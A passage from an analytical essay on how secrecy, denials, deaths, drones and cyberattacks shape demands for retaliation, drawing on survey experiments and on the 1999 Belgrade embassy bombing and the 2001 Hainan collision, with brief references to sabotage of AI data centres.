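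Israel had other reasons for silence. The Forward's *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic* mentions the legal and diplomatic trouble an admission would have caused and a wish not to give Israelis exaggerated faith in their armed forces.

Assad had failed to report the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he could hardly demand revenge for its destruction while denying that it had existed. Most victims are not in that position. For example, a company that sells access to its AI models could not plausibly deny having a data centre.

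### Denials that few people believe

Assad had a motive to go along with Israel's silence that ordinary citizens lack, so it is less clear that a transparently false denial would calm them. Bloch and McManus (2024) tested this in *Denying the Obvious* with 954 Americans, who read that ships identified by observers as Iranian had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Iran claimed responsibility in one version and denied any involvement in the other. The denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale and reduced support for air strikes by 22%.

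Doubt about who carried out the attack accounted for roughly a third of the denial's overall effect. Respondents who read the denial also worried less about damage to America's reputation and felt less insulted, which makes sense if people see an open claim of responsibility as a dare. The denial's effect was about 50% larger when the accused country was Qatar, a friendlier state. When another group read that satellite images, eyewitnesses and foreign intelligence all pointed to Iran, the effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

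An earlier experiment found no calming effect from denial. Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, asked 854 Americans about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland, with Russia as the likely culprit. Support for an air strike on Russian forces or for war was about the same whether Russia claimed the attack or denied it. Overwhelming evidence against Russia does not explain the difference between the two studies, because the explosion could still have been an accident. The attacker's power might explain it. Bloch and McManus chose weak attackers and expected denials to matter less when the attacker was strong, because many people would reject escalation in any case. A Chinese attack on the United States, or an American attack on China, would be closer to the Russian scenario.

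Denials can also give a government an excuse to hold back. Pischedda and Cheon cite Carson's observation about the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which Saudi Arabia and the United States both blamed on Iran. Without a claim of responsibility or conclusive proof, a tough military response would have looked illegitimate and cost them allied support. But people can direct their anger at a country without clear evidence that it was responsible. In 1898 Americans took up "Remember the Maine" as a call for war with Spain, although it was unclear whether Spain had sunk the ship.

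### A victim that hides its losses: Galwan, 2020

Sometimes a clash is public but the victim conceals its losses. On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Each government blamed the other. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and India announced the deaths within a day or so. China gave no figure for its own dead.

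Hu Xijin, then editor of the Communist Party tabloid *Global Times*, acknowledged Chinese casualties. He said Beijing was withholding the number as a gesture of goodwill, so that people in the two countries would not compare losses and grow angrier. This is close to Carson's argument, although governments also have less flattering reasons to conceal deaths.

The two governments had previously defused tension in this remote area quietly, according to The China Story's *The Sino-Indian Border Crisis*. This time both publics were watching, and Indians felt humiliated. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told opposition leaders that nobody had entered Indian territory, which reduced the need for a military response but brought accusations that he was covering for China. His government then banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

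On 19 February 2021, eight months after the fight, China announced that four of its soldiers had died. The two armies were by then withdrawing from Pangong Lake, another part of the disputed border, so public anger was less likely to worsen the crisis. State media honoured the men as heroes. Police detained several people who questioned the figure online. The best known was Qiu Ziming, a blogger with about 2.5 million followers, who had suggested that the real toll was higher. A court in Nanjing sentenced him to eight months in prison for defaming martyrs, under a criminal provision that took effect after he posted.

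The Asia Society report lists the Indian border among the disputes in which Beijing has used Chinese public opinion as a diplomatic weapon. After the deaths at Galwan, however, Beijing withheld the news most likely to inflame that opinion. This suggests that Chinese leaders can keep a damaging fact from most of their public for months when they want to avoid escalation, though conditions at Galwan made secrecy unusually easy. The valley has almost no inhabitants, and the army controlled access to the site and to the survivors.

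### What secrecy costs

A secret revealed late can do more harm than an early announcement. In the roundtable that Goddard introduced, Jessica Weeks argued that democratic leaders who conceal a foreign intervention run two political risks. While the intervention stays secret, the opposition can accuse them of failing to respond to a threat. If it leaks, voters may feel that their leaders evaded the usual checks on their power, even if those voters would have supported the policy.

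Carson conceded that covert action can look like inaction and called this a promising subject for research. His answer was that leaders can reveal a little. A president who has secretly retaliated with a cyberattack can privately brief the intelligence committees, which reassures the more hawkish members of Congress. This seems workable as long as those members want to be reassured, but a rival who wants the president's job may prefer to keep calling him weak, knowing that he cannot answer in public.

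Autocrats run some of the same risks. When Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022, the Russian defence ministry blamed a fire and said the crew had left the ship. Parents of missing conscripts then publicly demanded to know where their sons were. About a week later the ministry, which had not acknowledged the missile strike, admitted that one sailor had died and 27 were missing.

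Secrecy also makes an attack less persuasive. In Pischedda and Cheon's experiment, respondents were less willing to meet Russia's demand to stop arming Ukraine when Russia denied the attack. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that victims may think an unclaimed attack carried little risk for the attacker, and so doubt that the attacker would risk anything worse. They may also doubt that an attacker who lies about what it did will keep a promise to stop. Under MAIM, sabotage is supposed to persuade a government to slow down. Denying the sabotage makes it easier for that government to avoid retaliating, but could also make it less likely to slow down.

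A secret attack may also fail to warn other governments. Olmert had first asked Bush to bomb Al Kibar, partly because an American strike would have warned Iran against pursuing its own nuclear programme. By keeping its own strike secret, Israel gave up most of that public warning, though Iranian officials may well have worked out what had happened. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* suggests that the 2018 admission may have been a message to Iran, sent when the danger of Syrian retaliation had largely passed.

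Carson also says in the interview that an attacker may strike more often if it is confident that its victim will keep quiet, because attacking becomes less risky. A government that hides one act of sabotage to avoid a crisis could then face several more, and have to hide those too.

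## Deaths, unmanned machines and the demand for force

When people hear of an attack, they usually want to know first whether anyone died. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of the two men aboard died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*).

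Deaths might mark a threshold because people grieve for a dead pilot, who has a name and a family, but not for a wrecked drone. Norms of proportion could also explain it, since a leader who kills people over a broken machine may look like the aggressor. Or perhaps officials find it easy to call a machine replaceable. These explanations lead to different predictions. If grief drives the response, it should matter how much the public knows about the victims. If norms of proportion drive it, people should accept a reply that kills nobody, however angry they are. If replaceability drives it, losing a rare and expensive machine should bring a harsher response than losing a cheap one.

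### The Global Hawk

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump suggested that afternoon that someone "loose and stupid" might have fired by mistake. He also noted that the drone had no crew, and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

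He nevertheless approved strikes on three Iranian sites for that night, then cancelled them. The next morning he wrote on Twitter that he had asked how many people would die and a general had answered 150. He wrote that he had stopped the operation ten minutes before it was due to begin, and that killing that many people was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the loss of the Global Hawk did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is probably right, but escalation was only narrowly avoided. Trump's advisers recommended strikes even though no one had been aboard, and Trump approved them. He changed his mind only because of a casualty estimate that he might not have asked for.

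Iran seems to have observed the same threshold. One of its commanders said his forces had chosen not to fire at an American aircraft with 35 people aboard that was flying near the drone. Trump publicly thanked Iran for that restraint.

Within two days of the attack, the press reported that Trump had approved a cyberattack on Iran in response. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) describes the target as a computer system used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The operation let Trump say he had acted without killing anyone, but Americans had no pictures of it and had to rely on anonymous officials for the details.

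Hawks in Trump's own party were unhappy. Liz Cheney, then the third-ranking Republican in the House of Representatives, said that failing to respond to a direct provocation could be a very serious mistake. John Bolton, the national security adviser, later wrote in his memoir that he had never seen a president do anything so irrational. He also said that the figure of 150 came from government lawyers, not from the commanders. Other critics asked why the president had learned of the likely deaths only minutes before the attack. The criticism did Trump no obvious lasting harm, which suggests that failing to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft carried little political risk, even though this one cost more than most fighter jets.

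### Two attacks that killed Americans

On 27 December 2019 rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in northern Iraq, killing an American contractor and wounding several soldiers. The United States blamed Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran. Two days later American aircraft bombed five of the militia's sites in Iraq and Syria, killing at least 25 people. Militia supporters then stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. Iran fired missiles at American bases in reply.

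One death had led to the brink of war within two weeks. Grief for the victim can't explain much of this, because the press did not name the contractor, an Iraqi-born interpreter called Nawres Hamid, until after Soleimani was dead. The administration had also set its own threshold for force in mid-2019, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo reportedly warned Iran that killing even one American service member would bring a military response. Hamid was a civilian, but ignoring his death would still have made the warning look empty.

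Between October 2023 and late January 2024, Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 160 times, injuring dozens. The United States responded with occasional strikes on a few sites at a time. On 28 January, a drone launched by one of these militias killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the Syrian border. On 2 February, the United States struck more than 85 targets.

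Senator Lindsey Graham demanded strikes on Iran itself, but President Biden limited the strikes to targets in Iraq and Syria. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* describes the combination of heavy strikes on Iranian interests outside Iran and lighter cyberattacks on Iran as a mixture of resolve and assurance.

In the model of the leader's choice, the deaths in these two cases made the cost of inaction higher than it was after the loss of the Global Hawk, but the expected cost of retaliation, *K*, was also lower, because bombing a militia is much less dangerous than bombing Iran's own missile batteries. Tower 22 is the better evidence because it can be compared with earlier attacks by the same militias on the same forces. The militias had been trying to hit American bases for months, and this time a drone got through. The American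 response was many times larger because of an outcome that was partly luck, much as support for force rose after the fatal collision in Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang's experiment.

### What officers chose

Lin-Greenberg tested the threshold more directly by running the same crisis game with a crewed aircraft and with a drone. In the game, a fictional country, Katunia, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team half an hour to recommend a response. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed aircraft of similar capability and the four people aboard.

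All three teams whose aircrews were killed recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If three teams had been going to recommend strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be these three is 1 in 35. That is a strong result for a study with only 28 players, though other officers might behave differently.

The drone teams did respond. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, gave future drones a fighter escort, and warned that it would use force if Katunia attacked again. Players worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, but they also joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

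The teams with dead crews used angrier language. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel. Even so, the teams mostly discussed preventing further attacks and protecting America's reputation, and they picked targets that would limit Katunian casualties. Anger may have made them more willing to take risks, but they explained their choices mainly as deterrence.

A Predator cost about $4 million and the crewed aircraft $17 million, so the games alone cannot rule out that price influenced the teams' responses, although the teams whose crews died never mentioned money. The Global Hawk case is evidence against that explanation, because the drone cost far more than either aircraft and its loss still brought no air strike.

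Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than an unmanned one, even when the pilot was rescued or captured. Danger to people may therefore be enough to provoke a stronger response, and this could apply to an attack that set fire to a data centre even if the staff escaped.

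A captured pilot is also much harder to hide than a wrecked drone. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the United States claimed the plane had been studying the weather. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, disproved this by revealing that he had the pilot alive. Both governments would have found it easier to let the matter drop if the plane had carried no pilot.

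It is less clear whether officers elsewhere share these instincts. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would react. The Turkish shootdowns of 2015 suggest that Russia's leaders draw a similar distinction, but these are only two incidents, and no comparable evidence is available for China.

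### When the weapon is a computer

Deaths increase public demand for force less when a cyberattack causes them. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 1,000 Americans how the United States should respond to an attack on a power plant. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the design. Nine scenarios combined three weapons (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout), so the researchers could change the weapon while holding the effect constant.

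Good Authority, a political science website, reports that when the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. If people cared only about matching the harm, these figures should have been about the same.

It is not obvious why they weren't. *Responding to Uncertainty* points out that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological reactions, so a lack of fear is a poor explanation. People may doubt that anyone can identify a hacker reliably, and they may also expect a cyber conflict to go badly. Marks reports that many respondents opposed even digital retaliation, often because they thought the United States, which depends heavily on the internet, would suffer more in a long exchange.

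Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, studied smaller attacks. Their October 2018 experiment involved 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. A control group watched nothing, and the rest watched realistic television news reports. In the lethal reports, terrorists derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In the others, an attack on a railway network led to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each outcome had a cyber version and a conventional version. The table gives average support for military and cyber strikes, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

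| Outcome | Cyberattack | Conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seven passengers killed | 3.26 | 3.42 |
| Money stolen, nobody killed | 3.02 | 3.23 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack must kill before it provokes the same demand for retaliation as a conventional attack. The results point in that direction, but the differences are small. Nationality mattered more than deaths, since average support for retaliation was 3.64 among Israelis who had seen only the cyber theft and 3.24 among Americans who had seen a cyberattack kill seven people. In the American sample, support after the lethal conventional attack was not clearly different from support after any other attack.

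The study also conflicts less with Kreps and Schneider's than it seems to. Support was slightly lower after the lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional one, and the gap was wider in Britain and Israel. The gap fell just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the two attacks provoke equal anger, and it is compatible with cyberattacks provoking somewhat less.

The control group watched no report, yet its average was 3.33, close to the averages after the lethal attacks. A follow-up with 737 people found that people asked about an unspecified attack imagined one with many casualties. The public may likewise assume that many people have died in the first hours after a real attack, before anyone has counted the dead. If so, a government that wants restraint would do well to announce quickly that nobody has died, provided it is sure.

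Anger, but not anxiety, explained part of the demand for strikes. *Terrified or Enraged?*, which combined an experiment on 5,499 Americans with social media posts after sixteen real attacks, also found that anger was the dominant reaction to terrorism and increased support for retaliation. Deaths probably increase the demand for force partly by making people angry. But anger alone is a poor guide to the size of the response, since furious people can still prefer a proportionate one. Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* describes 277 runs of a wargame in which players tended to use cyber operations to respond proportionately, as Trump had done. The general public shared this preference.

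Opinion after a real hack that killed nobody fits the same pattern. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had entered American government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* found that only 13% of American women supported a physical response, while half supported sanctions. Only 48% of Americans had seen much news about the hack, which may partly explain the muted reaction.

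### A threshold or a slope

If there were a true threshold, the first death would change opinion far more than later ones. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found something like this when they asked 2,000 Americans about Russian cyberattacks that either emptied bank accounts or caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants. The meltdowns, which killed hundreds or thousands, raised support for air strikes by about 32%. Making either kind of attack about ten times bigger added only 4%, which could have been chance.

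A meltdown frightens people for reasons other than the number of dead, so the study can't separate the effect of deaths from that of radiation. Kreps and Das acknowledge that the two scenarios were qualitatively different. The deaths made people more willing to bomb Russia but had no effect on support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack.

In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) randomly varied several features of a cyberattack to estimate how much each one mattered. Respondents preferred to retaliate in kind, but became more willing to escalate as casualties and economic damage mounted. In a passage quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), they write that there is "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". This gradual pattern seems to describe public opinion better than a fixed threshold does. It also means that an attack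 that kills no one can still raise support for escalation if it does enough economic damage.

Expected deaths can also increase support for force. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as expected American troop deaths rose. The motive is presumably to save lives rather than avenge deaths. A leader who wants to retaliate for an attack that killed no one could therefore point to the deaths the next one might cause.

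Once a war has begun, however, casualties tend to reduce support for fighting it, according to earlier research noted in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). A public that demands retaliation for the deaths of three soldiers may turn against the operation after thirty more die, which gives a leader reason to hesitate even when public anger is at its peak.

### Cases that break the rule

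Two attacks on American warships in the Persian Gulf show that the number of deaths alone does not reliably predict retaliation. In May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. In April 1988 the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit an Iranian mine, which injured ten sailors but killed none. Four days later the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels.

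The difference lay in who had attacked and why. Washington leaned towards Iraq in the war, so it had reason to accept Iraq's apology, but it regarded Iran as an enemy and the minelaying as deliberate. Deaths may increase the public's demand for force, but a plausible explanation that the attack was an accident can reduce it, especially when the government wants to believe that explanation.

Governments have also chosen not to use force after deliberate killings. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people aboard. Lin-Greenberg cites the large military mobilisation that followed as a sign that deaths raise tension. But President Nixon, who was already fighting a war in Vietnam, never ordered a strike. China also did not use force after its citizens were killed in Belgrade in 1999 and off Hainan in 2001.

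Objects can matter as much as people when they stand for a nation or a faith. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the golden dome of the al-Askari shrine in Samarra, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. The explosion killed nobody, but reprisals against Sunnis killed hundreds of people within days. This violence was between communities, not states, so it is weak evidence of what a government would have ordered. A failed attack can also prompt retaliation. In June 1993 President Clinton fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters over a plot to kill his predecessor, George H. W. Bush, who was unharmed.

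A death is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for retaliation. It makes force more likely, and the effect seems strongest when the attack was plainly deliberate and the attacked state has a target it can hit without starting a major war. When nobody dies, the symbolic value of what was hit probably matters more than its price.

### Cheap targets and repeated attacks

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" (quoted in Space Daily). States can show that they are serious by shooting at each other's machines without starting a war, but they may do so more often. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought retaliation was unlikely.

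Repeated attacks can become likely to kill someone even if each one is unlikely to. If each attack has a 1% chance of causing a death, independently of the others, the chance that somebody has died is about 50% after 69 attacks and about 80% after 160. The real risk varies from one attack to the next, but the militias around Tower 22 were in roughly this position. Each mild response made the next attack look safe, while the cumulative chance of a death kept growing.

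The victim can try to stop this early by threatening to use force if it is attacked again, as one of the drone teams did. But a public threat that fails adds an audience cost over a machine the leader had been prepared to lose.

Even when no one dies, Lin-Greenberg also expects states to respond more harshly to repeated drone losses once those losses seriously weaken their ability to operate, and expects countries with small drone fleets to reach that point sooner. The United States could replace a Global Hawk, but a country with only a few such drones has more reason to fight over losing one.

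## Allowing or stopping protest: China in 1999 and 2001

American bombs killed three Chinese journalists in 1999, and a collision with an American spy plane killed a Chinese pilot in 2001. Many Chinese people were furious both times, but China did not use force. The government let students march on the American embassy in 1999 but kept them away from it in 2001. According to one theory, that choice indicated what China would do next.

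### How permitting a protest can show resolve

Fearon's argument leaves autocrats with a problem. A leader who has no voters to fear will find it hard to convince a rival that he can't afford to back down. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that street protests can do some of the work that elections do in a democracy. She developed the argument in a book, *Powerful Patriots* (2014), which also covers protests against Japan. It runs roughly as follows:

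1. A foreign government does something that makes people want to protest. The autocrat has to decide quickly whether to let them, because it is much easier to turn back a few hundred students on the first morning than a hundred thousand on the third day.
2. Letting them march is risky. The crowd may attack foreigners, draw in people with other grievances, or turn on the government for being weak.
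3. Once the crowd is out, a concession to the foreigners becomes more dangerous too, because angry people are already on the street to object to it. Using force against patriots would make the rulers look like traitors.
4. A government that privately wants to settle would rather avoid all this. Foreigners who see it permit protest can therefore infer that it probably means to hold out. They may also offer concessions because they don't want to deal with the instability that could follow if they refuse.
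5. A government that stops the protest accepts some resentment from its own nationalists to keep its freedom to compromise. Foreigners can infer that it wants to settle.

The inference works only if foreigners can see what the government is doing. Protest must also be risky enough to deter a government that wants to settle, but the government must be able to stop it, since otherwise allowing it isn't a choice. For the threat of instability to win concessions, foreigners must prefer a stable regime to a collapsing one.

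A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the middle two conditions matter. Suppose American officials initially think there is a 50% chance that Beijing means to hold out. The table shows how far they should revise that estimate, depending on how often each kind of government would permit protest.

| Situation | Permits protest if it means to hold out | Permits protest if it wants to settle | Estimate after protest is permitted | Estimate after protest is stopped |
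|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, but possible to stop | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Made safe by buses and police | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Almost impossible to stop | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

Every precaution the government takes to control a march also makes the march less convincing to foreigners. A ban can be ambiguous too, because a regime that fears all crowds would ban a protest whether or not it wanted to settle.

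### The bombing in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the US Air Force dropped five 2,000-pound guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency and Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, a married couple who worked for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. They also injured more than twenty other people.

The director of the CIA and the US defence secretary said that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency and had the wrong location for it. China's leaders didn't believe them. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu, 2008) reports that they suspected "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services. Wu, a Chinese scholar whose interviews included a senior Chinese officer and a senior Chinese diplomat, thinks they may have reached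 this conclusion too soon. In June an American envoy took the results of an investigation to Beijing, and the Chinese government rejected them. The CIA dismissed one officer the following year and reprimanded six others.

The leaders met on the morning of 8 May, expected students to protest, and decided not to stop them. According to Wu, they regarded protest as a legitimate way to express the country's indignation. President Jiang Zemin and Premier Zhu Rongji were also badly placed to argue for a mild response. Jiang had promoted a partnership with the United States. Zhu had returned from Washington a month earlier without the trade deal he wanted, and then faced complaints that he had offered too much for it.

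The Communist Party was nervous that spring. About 10,000 followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong had surrounded the leadership compound on 25 April, and the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings was four weeks away. Officials therefore took the students to the embassy district by bus and steered them along approved routes. A march across Beijing would have blocked traffic and might have attracted laid-off workers with their own complaints.

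The crowds were still far larger than the leaders had expected, and the protests spread across the country. In Beijing, protesters threw stones at the American embassy, badly damaging it and trapping Ambassador James Sasser inside for several days. In Chengdu, they burned the American consul general's residence.

On the afternoon of 9 May the leaders met again. That evening Vice-President Hu Jintao went on television, asked people to stay calm and protest within the law, and promised to protect foreigners. Universities sent staff to escort the marchers, and more police guarded the embassies of NATO countries. But at the meeting the leaders also put pressure on Washington by postponing high-level military contacts and arms control talks, suspending the human rights dialogue, and authorising the Beijing city government to approve more student marches.

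The Americans began apologising early but badly. Sasser apologised on the first morning. President Clinton told reporters in Oklahoma that the bombing was a "tragic mistake", then defended the air war in the same conversation. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright delivered a letter of regret in person to the Chinese embassy in Washington, but the letter also accused China of siding with Yugoslavia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. When Clinton tried to telephone Jiang, the Chinese at first declined to arrange the call.

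On 10 May Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Sasser that the United States must apologise openly and officially, investigate the attack thoroughly, publish the results promptly, and severely punish those responsible. Clinton publicly apologised to the Chinese people the same day. By then the Chinese authorities were winding down the protests. The police began to admit only groups with written permission, and universities persuaded students to go back to class. Chinese media started to broadcast the American apologies on 11 May, when only a few hundred protesters remained, and the marches were over by 12 May. Jiang took Clinton's call on 14 May.

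The United States later paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China paid $2.87 million for the damage to American missions.

### The collision near Hainan

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 electronic surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The fighter broke up and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost at sea. The EP-3 lost its nose cone and fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control. He landed without permission at Lingshui, the Hainan base Wang had taken off from. China detained the 24 Americans aboard for 11 days.

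Each government blamed the other's pilot. China said that the EP-3 had suddenly swerved into a jet flying 400 metres away. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) found this implausible, since even an awkward fighter could easily avoid a slow propeller plane at that distance. The Pentagon had counted 44 interceptions in the preceding months, six of them within 30 feet, and had photographs of Wang showing his email address to an American crew. Chinese officials also had grounds for complaint, because the Americans had been flying more often and closer to the coast since mid-2000.

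Chinese leaders concluded from the first reports that the collision was an accident, unlike the Belgrade bombing, and that they should settle the matter quickly. The Americans could not have known this. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, recalled in an interview with the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the Foreign Ministry took almost 12 hours to receive the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. It was a Sunday, and most senior leaders were out of town planting trees.

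The silence made the dispute worse. On 2 April President George W. Bush publicly demanded access to the crew, and three American destroyers on their way home stayed near Hainan. The White House withdrew the ships the next day, but by then Jiang had demanded an apology and an end to surveillance flights along the coast.

In his memoir, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident between China and the United States*, Tang (2009) writes that people online called for demonstrations outside the American embassy and even for the government to put the crew on trial. This time officials forbade students to march, and only sporadic protests took place. On 3 April the Party's propaganda department told the media how to cover the collision. Newspapers could report the public's anger, but they also told readers that the best way to defend China was to work hard and make it strong.

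Instead of allowing protests, the government gave people a search to join and a hero to honor. By Tang's count, more than 100,000 people took part in the two-week search for Wang, with 113 sorties by warships and 115 by aircraft. Wang's widow, Ruan Guoqin, wrote an open letter rebuking Bush, and on 14 April the navy declared Wang a revolutionary martyr. Some people found an outlet online, beyond police control, as Chinese and American hackers defaced each other's websites for part of that spring.

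### What the army told the leaders

The Chinese account of the collision had to come from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes the navy and its pilots. Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* (2001), inferred how it probably reached the leadership. Officers at Lingshui would have questioned the second fighter pilot, Zhao Yu, and examined the ground controllers' radar data. Their version then probably passed through several layers of command before any civilian saw it, and senior officers had good reason to make it more flattering.

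Civilian leaders would have found the army's account hard to challenge. They couldn't accuse the army of lying to the Party without strong evidence, and they couldn't get that evidence without questioning the account. Jiang also needed the generals' support because he wanted to stay on as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The account, with its American bully and Chinese victim, also suited public opinion. Mulvenon argues that it left the leaders unable to accept less than an apology, an explanation, compensation and an end to the flights.

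Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific at the time, discusses the reports from Hainan in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), an oral history for the 25th anniversary. He says he learned at a seminar in Beijing that leaders had received five conflicting reports, including one from the provincial governor and one from the senior Party official. If he is right, the army did not fully control the information. The leaders needed time to choose between rival versions, and they may have chosen the army's partly because it was the safest to defend in public.

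Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, suspected that Chinese diplomats had believed the army's account. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), he describes a meeting at the Foreign Ministry where Prueher, a retired admiral and navy pilot, used his hands to show why a slow plane could not have veered into a jet flying alongside it, 300 metres away. Muscular men in leather jackets, whom Moriarty took for army officers, stared straight ahead, while the men in suits below them looked shocked. Facial expressions are weak evidence, but Wu also wonders how accurate the army's information was, and notes that the Chinese side stopped pressing the question of blame once negotiations began.

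### The letter of the two sorries

Prueher says the two sides wasted two days arguing about who was at fault. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist who had worked in Clinton's White House, then told him the Chinese would never admit fault. With Secretary of State Colin Powell's approval, Prueher dropped the subject, and the two sides turned to what the United States could say it was sorry for.

During a state visit to Chile, Jiang gave the Americans a hint by remarking that people who bump into each other in the street say "excuse me". Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, recalls telling Bush that this meant Jiang did not need a formal apology.

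Tang counts eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April and six drafts of a letter. In the first draft the United States expressed only concern about the pilot, in the second it expressed regret but refused to apologise, and the fifth introduced the words "very sorry". Powell called the final version, dated 11 April, the letter of the two sorries. In it, the United States said it was very sorry for the loss of Wang Wei and very sorry that its plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but it accepted no blame for the collision.

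Both governments could present this letter at home as a success. Prueher signed it so that neither Bush nor Powell would have apologised for anything. Tang had language experts polish the Chinese translation, which used a phrase that can mean either deep regret or deep apology. He put on a dark suit to receive the letter and told the public that the Americans had apologised. The crew flew out the next morning. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, Chinese respondents disliked concessions made under American military threats. This suggests why it mattered that the destroyers had gone and that the release looked like a favour granted after an apology.

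Hawks on both sides were dissatisfied. Johnson told ADST that some American commentators thought the letter went too far and sounded like an apology. In China, officers complained in interviews reported by Mulvenon that the crew had left with none of the four conditions met, and some saw this as civilian weakness. But the army's newspaper said that the troops trusted Jiang's leadership more than ever. On 13 April, with the crew safe, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld embarrassed the Chinese negotiators further by showing a video of an earlier dangerous interception.

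Surveillance flights resumed on 7 May. China refused to let the EP-3 fly home, so American technicians cut it up and sent it back on a Russian cargo plane. According to the Congressional Research Service, China then asked for about $1 million in costs. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China rejected.

### What American officials inferred

Weiss concludes from these two crises that China's handling of protest affected American beliefs about its resolve. Wilder's memories support this for 2001. He told The Wire China that after the Belgrade bombing people had posted calls to attack American missions, whereas in 2001 censors deleted such calls at once. His analysts concluded that the central government did not want the crisis to grow, and advised the White House to say as little as possible and wait for the mourning to end.

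He was speaking 25 years later, when Weiss's theory was well known among China specialists, so hindsight may have made the inference seem clearer than it was at the time. Wilder's team also gave great weight to Jiang's decision to leave for Latin America on 4 April, because they thought he would have stayed if he had been worried about a crisis. Johnson remembers the same trip as the moment when the Chinese side stopped making decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with Tang's eleven rounds of talks.

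Bush's staff were not much reassured. They kept calling Wilder to ask whether he was sure, and people in Washington, who were mainly concerned about the crew, worried privately about a "hostage situation". Moriarty's Chinese contacts expected credit for the quiet streets and asked him whether they hadn't handled this crisis much better than the last one. He replied that they seemed to be holding people hostage on Hainan.

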